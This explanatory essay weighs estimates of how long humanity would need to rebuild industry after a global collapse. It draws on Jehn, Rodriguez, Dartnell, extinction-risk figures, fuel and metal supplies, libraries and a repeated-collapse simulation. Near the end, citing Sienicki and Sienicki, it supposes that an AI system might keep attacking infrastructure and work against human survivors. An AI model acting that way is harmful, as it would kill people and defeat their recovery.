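Total output also depends on population size. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the population took about two centuries to recover. If a third died, the population then grew by about 0.2 percent a year. At that rate, a population cut to a tenth would need more than 1,100 years to recover. At 2 percent, about the fastest the world's population has ever grown, recovery would take 116 years.

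Most published estimates concern the return of industrial technology, which could happen long before a society produced as much as the world does today.

### Adding up the steps of history

*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Florian Jehn, 2024) divides the path from hunting and gathering to modern industry into three steps and uses historical data to estimate how long each would take.

| Step | Years | Evidence |
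|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to farming | about 2,000 | How long farming took to become established in the Near East, and how long prehistoric populations took to recover from declines |
| Farming to a complex pre-industrial state | about 2,500 | Growth curves fitted to historical records from 23 regions |
| Pre-industrial state to modern industry | about 500 | The falling share of workers in farming since about 1500 |

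The steps add up to 5,000 years. Allowing for uncertainty in each one gives a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

The last step can be much faster. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 percent in 50 years, but it could copy technology from countries that had already industrialised. Jehn therefore keeps the 500-year figure for a world in which no such country is left.

That figure covers only the transition itself, counted from about 1500, when the share of workers in farming began to fall. Complex farming societies had existed for thousands of years without any such fall, so a rebuilt society might also wait a long time for the transition to begin. Jehn accepts this and assumes good conditions for every step.

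In other ways the total is too pessimistic, because it doesn't account for books or salvaged machines that would help survivors. The full 5,000 years applies only if people lose farming altogether. About a quarter of the world's workers farm today, so tens of millions of farmers would probably survive even if 90 percent of people died. For most collapses, only the last one or two steps are relevant.

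### Speeding up the first industrialisation

Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied how humanity might recover from a collapse, wrote a longer analysis between October 2019 and April 2020. More than two years later, she posted it because other researchers were already building on it, but warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong.

She assumes that survivors lose both industry and farming but take up farming again within years. She then asks how long a farming society would wait for an industrial revolution if history ran again, treating the revolution as an event with the same chance of happening every year. The average wait is

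average wait = t / ln(1 / (1 − p))

where t is the time it took in real history and p is the share of re-run histories that would have got there at least as soon. Her best case assumes an even chance (p = 0.5) and gives about 10,000 years. Her pessimistic case assumes that Britain was lucky (p = 0.1) and gives about 90,000. The two don't quite match. With t at 9,500 years, the formula does give 90,000 for the pessimistic case, but it gives 13,700 for the best case. This is a small slip beside the other uncertainties.

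Rodriguez then estimates how much faster survivors would be than the first farmers.

| What differs after a collapse | Recovery speeds up by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but fewer natural resources | 0.5–1.5 |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1–2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5–10 |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9–1 |
| All multiplied together | about 3–90 |

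Dividing 10,000 years by these factors gives 100 to 3,700 years at best. Dividing 90,000 gives 1,000 to 33,000 years at worst.

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method. Rodriguez expects them to outlast the collapse because many are centuries old, but she calls this view very speculative. Without that factor, the best case becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years and the worst case 10,000 to 165,000. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a popular handbook for restarting civilisation, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he drafted a guide to setting up a democracy but threw it away because he thought whoever had the biggest gun would decide.

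The two estimates roughly agree despite their different methods. Jehn's last two steps total 3,000 years, which is within the best-case range Rodriguez gives from the same starting point. This agreement is weak evidence because both estimates draw on the same single history.

### Surviving until recovery

People can only rebuild industry if they don't die out first. If the natural risk of extinction is 1 in N each year, the chance of surviving T years is

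chance = exp(−T / N)

Rodriguez takes two values of N from a 2019 study of natural extinction risk. Judging by how long the human genus has survived, the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 870,000. Our own species has a much shorter history, which supports only a weaker limit: the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

| Recovery time | Chance of survival at 1 in 870,000 | Chance of survival at 1 in 14,000 |
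|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 93% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 77% |
| 33,000 years | 96% | 9% |

For the longest recoveries, she puts the chance of survival at 97 percent at the lower risk and 32 percent at the higher one. The 32 percent is more than three times the 9 percent in the table, apparently because she lets the recovery time vary at random, so some societies recover early. At the lower risk, which she considers more realistic, survival is very likely by either calculation.

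However, the formula leaves out the chance that people survive as farmers for hundreds of thousands of years and never industrialise again. If that chance were 20 percent, the odds of recovery would drop from between 96 and 99.99 percent to between 77 and 80 percent. The formula also covers only natural dangers, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Survivors could still find old weapons, and a small population may be easier to wipe out than today's.

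Rodriguez now thinks stagnation is more likely than she did when she wrote the draft, mainly because of climate change. Farming began in several places soon after the climate stabilised about 11,700 years ago, which suggests farming needs a stable climate. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years.

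### Would there be another industrial revolution?

The philosopher Karim Jebari (2019), in *Civilization re-emerging after a catastrophic collapse*, argues that industry is more fragile than farming. Farming arose independently in many places, but industrialisation only in Britain. China and Bengal had most of the conditions historians usually cite, such as capital-intensive manufacturing, but did not industrialise. On this view, Britain needed a good deal of luck to industrialise, and survivors of a collapse could not count on doing it again.

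*Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (MichaelA, 2020), a forum post about the talk, suggests another reason why industrialization began independently only once. Farming spread slowly enough that other regions had thousands of years to invent it themselves, but industry reached most of the world within decades, before any other region had time to develop its own. If this is right, the single occurrence is weak evidence of how hard it was to industrialize.

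Cases where a society nearly industrialised are harder to dismiss. Under the Song dynasty, between 960 and 1127, China had blast furnaces, water-powered textile machines and ships that carried hundreds of tons. Registered households nearly tripled in about 120 years. The growth stalled in the thirteenth century, when the dynasty fell. Some historians think a large enough market would have been sufficient for industry to take off. Others think Britain also needed coal, colonies, expensive labour and a culture that rewarded invention.

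Several of these conditions might return after a collapse. Labour would be scarce because so many people had died, and that would give owners a reason to buy machines. But survivors would have plenty of empty land, and many would probably rather farm it than work for wages. Factories would also have few customers, because the population would be small and scattered. The number of survivors and how well they can trade may therefore matter more than their inventiveness.

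Survivors living among the ruins of power stations would also know that technological progress is possible, which the Song engineers did not. In a reply to MichaelA's post, David Manheim argues that people were slow to develop technology mainly because they lacked this knowledge. Knowing this is a good reason to expect survivors to keep trying, but they would still need a way to make affordable steel.

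*The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026) applies a model in which humanity had to pass several unlikely steps in order. It assumes six steps and dates the start of the revolution to about 1700. In such a model, recovery time depends on how many steps survivors have to repeat. A society that kept writing, farming and metalworking would have fewer to repeat than one that lost them, but nobody knows which steps were hard.

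Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out. He is more concerned about which political systems and values would dominate the recovered world. Jebari likewise expects a recovered civilisation to differ greatly from today's.

### Fuel and metal the second time

The industrial revolution ran on coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since burned much of it. But Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that large amounts remain near the surface, for instance in China and Russia, and that people could dig it from open pits. He thinks survivors would struggle to find oil, because producers have already taken most of what is easy to reach.

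Rodriguez points to the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, a surface mine that produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. That output depends on giant shovels and diesel lorries, so it shows there is coal to mine, but not how fast survivors could dig it. Most survivors would also be far from the mine and would need railways or ships to bring them the coal.

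Survivors without coal could use charcoal, as ironworkers did for centuries and as part of Brazil's steel industry still does. If a hectare of managed woodland yields enough charcoal each year for one tonne of iron, today's annual steel output of about 1.9 billion tonnes would require nearly half of the world's forests. But 800 million survivors using 100 kilograms each a year would need only 80 million hectares, or about 2 percent. Forests would also grow back on abandoned farmland within a decade or two. Wood would become scarce again as the population grew. Dartnell notes that Britain had already cut down the forests near its towns by the time of Elizabeth I, and the rising price of wood pushed people towards coal.

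Solar panels can't replace fuel at the start, because making them requires silicon about as pure as that in computer chips. Windmills and water wheels are easier to build. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. That could run a good workshop, but it is only about half of the roughly 90,000 kilowatt-hours of energy, in all forms, that the average American uses each year. Mirrors that focus sunlight can also drive steam engines. Dartnell worries most about the concentrated heat needed to smelt metal and make cement, which wind, water and mirrors are bad at providing.

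Metal would be easier to find than it was during the first industrialization, because huge amounts have already been mined and refined. Even badly rusted steel is a rich ore, and survivors could melt scrap for a long time before they needed a blast furnace. Salvaged tools would also let them skip some slow steps. Learning to cut a precise screw thread took 200 to 300 years, but one good screw from an old lathe can guide the cutting of many more. Concrete is harder to reuse, and most of the easily mined sulphur, the raw material for sulphuric acid, industry's most important acid, is gone. Chemists would have to extract sulphur from iron pyrite, which is common but takes more skill to process.

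The argument that a shortage of fossil fuels would hinder recovery is therefore strongest for a late collapse or a second one. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that we should stop burning fossil fuels soon, partly so that some remain for survivors. Buying mines to keep their coal in the ground is difficult in the United States, where owners lose federal coal leases if they don't mine them. If a collapse came within the next few decades, a fuel shortage would probably slow recovery but not prevent it.

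### Books and small populations

The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts 700,000 in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to a nuclear alliance, and about 80,000 in countries that a nuclear war would probably spare and that are so dry that books could last for centuries. Written knowledge is therefore very unlikely to be lost completely.

The idea of protecting knowledge from catastrophe is old. After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked the university's chief librarian about microfilming the most important books and burying about ten copies around the country. The librarian drew up a plan to film 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped the plan because they feared the news would cause panic and expected libraries in smaller university towns to survive anyway.

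Surviving books may be hard to use because, as Dartnell points out, most of them explain how people make things now, which doesn't help someone who has none of the tools. He would prefer manuals that lead from one level of technology to the next, with different starting points depending on how much survivors had lost. Some of this material exists. He collected about 10 gigabytes of guides to simple technology for poor countries, and found 80 percent useless and about 5 percent superb. A stored AI model could help people search such a collection if they still had a working computer.

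A few tests suggest that people can follow instructions of this kind. Dartnell made glass over a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash. In the 1980s a machinist built a metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and others have since done the same. But these people had spare time, food that others had grown, and experts they could ask. Dartnell says that a realistic test would need thousands of people and could take decades, so nobody has run one.

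Written instructions also leave out tacit knowledge, which a small population would find harder to keep. Most apprentices end up slightly worse than their teacher, so a craft declines unless someone occasionally surpasses the teacher. If one apprentice in 200 does, a community with ten apprentices has a 5 percent chance of producing such a person in each generation, while a region with a thousand has a 99 percent chance. Trade and travel let settlements learn from each other, so they are almost as important as the total number of survivors.

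Examples in plain sight don't always help either. The people of the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, lost the ability to build seagoing canoes. Europeans largely forgot how to make concrete buildings until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch?* quotes someone who argues that aqueducts are worthless without a society to maintain them. Rodriguez replies that neither the islanders nor the Romans had printed books in libraries all over the world. Books would help more with knowledge such as germ theory, which people can apply as soon as they read it, than with toolmaking or chemistry, which take practice. Boiling water and treating diarrhoea with sugar, salt and clean water would save many lives and help the population regrow.

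### A simulation of repeated collapse

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated civilisations that collapse and recover several times. They wanted to know how much of the time a civilisation is active, partly because astronomers could detect a distant one only during its active periods. They simulated each of ten imagined futures for humanity 200 times over 1,000 years.

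In the simulation, a civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out, and in some futures it can also collapse at random in any year. It restarts after a set number of years (the recovery delay) with a set share of its original resources (the recovery fraction).

In one future, called Ouroboros, a civilisation has 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after 615 years. After 70 years it restarts with 35 percent of those resources, or 280 units, which last 215 years. It then collapses for another 70 years and is active again for the last 30. In total it is active for 860 of the 1,000 years, close to the 87 percent reported for the randomised runs.

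In most of the futures that collapse, the recovery fraction and the rate of resource use affect the results most. Blanco and colleagues conclude that people can prepare for recovery by raising the recovery fraction, for example with seed vaults and stores of essential knowledge. The Svalbard seed vault in Norway already holds more than a million samples.

Their advice is sensible, but the simulation adds little evidence for it. The researchers chose the recovery values to fit each story and say they did not base them on observation. They set the delay at 100 years or less, and every civilisation recovers when the delay ends. The simulation therefore can't show whether industry would return or how long that would take. Over many cycles, Ouroboros is active 75 percent of the time with its 70-year delay, but only 30 percent with the 500 years Jehn estimates for the last step.

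The model's resources also return to the same level after every collapse, which may be reasonable for forests and soil but not for coal. If each restart began with 35 percent of the previous stock, the active periods would shrink from 615 years to 215, then 75, and so on, and would never total more than about 950 years. The surviving level of technology has almost no effect on the results because it changes neither resource use nor recovery in the equations, though in a real society it would surely affect both.

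### Could losing infrastructure be enough?

Past collapses were often slower and milder than people imagine. Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, writes in Aeon that the Maya decline took three centuries and that writing, trade and city life continued afterwards. But he expects a modern collapse to be worse, because people now depend more on infrastructure and few could live off the land. Organisations also hold much of the knowledge that individuals once had.

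A global loss of electricity and industry would kill people mainly through hunger and disease. If harvests fell by about half, most people might live if governments shared out all the crops, but billions could die if distribution failed. Even then, the survivors would be much better placed to rebuild than the hunter-gatherers in the longest recovery estimates. If half of humanity died, 4 billion people would remain, including most kinds of engineer, and most factories would still be standing.

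A collapse would probably set industry back by centuries only if it outlasted the people who knew how to run that industry. If careers last 40 years and no one new is trained, the last of them would retire after four decades. Losing infrastructure would be unlikely to cause such a long breakdown by itself, because survivors would start repairing what they could within weeks. Something else would have to keep them from rebuilding or kill far more people.

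Nuclear war would destroy cities, and the smoke could darken the sky and ruin harvests. Blanco and colleagues cite an estimate that the resulting famine could affect more than five billion people. A severe pandemic would kill people but leave their machines and books, which Dartnell considers an easier starting point for rebuilding. AI-enabled attacks could contribute to either disaster, or continue for years and undo repairs, as Russia's strikes have done in Ukraine.

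Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* against treating severe disruption as proof of permanent collapse. Arguing that a collapse would be permanent requires separate explanations of how the damage spreads worldwide, why nobody stops it, and why survivors can't recover. For attacks on infrastructure, the last step is the least certain. Survivors could rebuild if the attacker lost interest, so the greatest danger is an AI system that keeps operating and works against them, though it would also need electricity and spare parts.

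Recovery would also be much faster if one industrial region survived. *Resilience*, a collection of research notes, reproduces the abstract of a study by King that shortlists countries, including New Zealand, whose conditions might let them keep part of their complex economy through a global collapse. If such a country had 0.1 percent of the world's old output, and its economy grew by 3 percent a year and spread to other regions, it would match the old world's output in 234 years, or in 102 years at 7 percent growth. But New Zealand imports most of its machinery, so it would first have to keep its power stations and farm equipment working with the parts it had.
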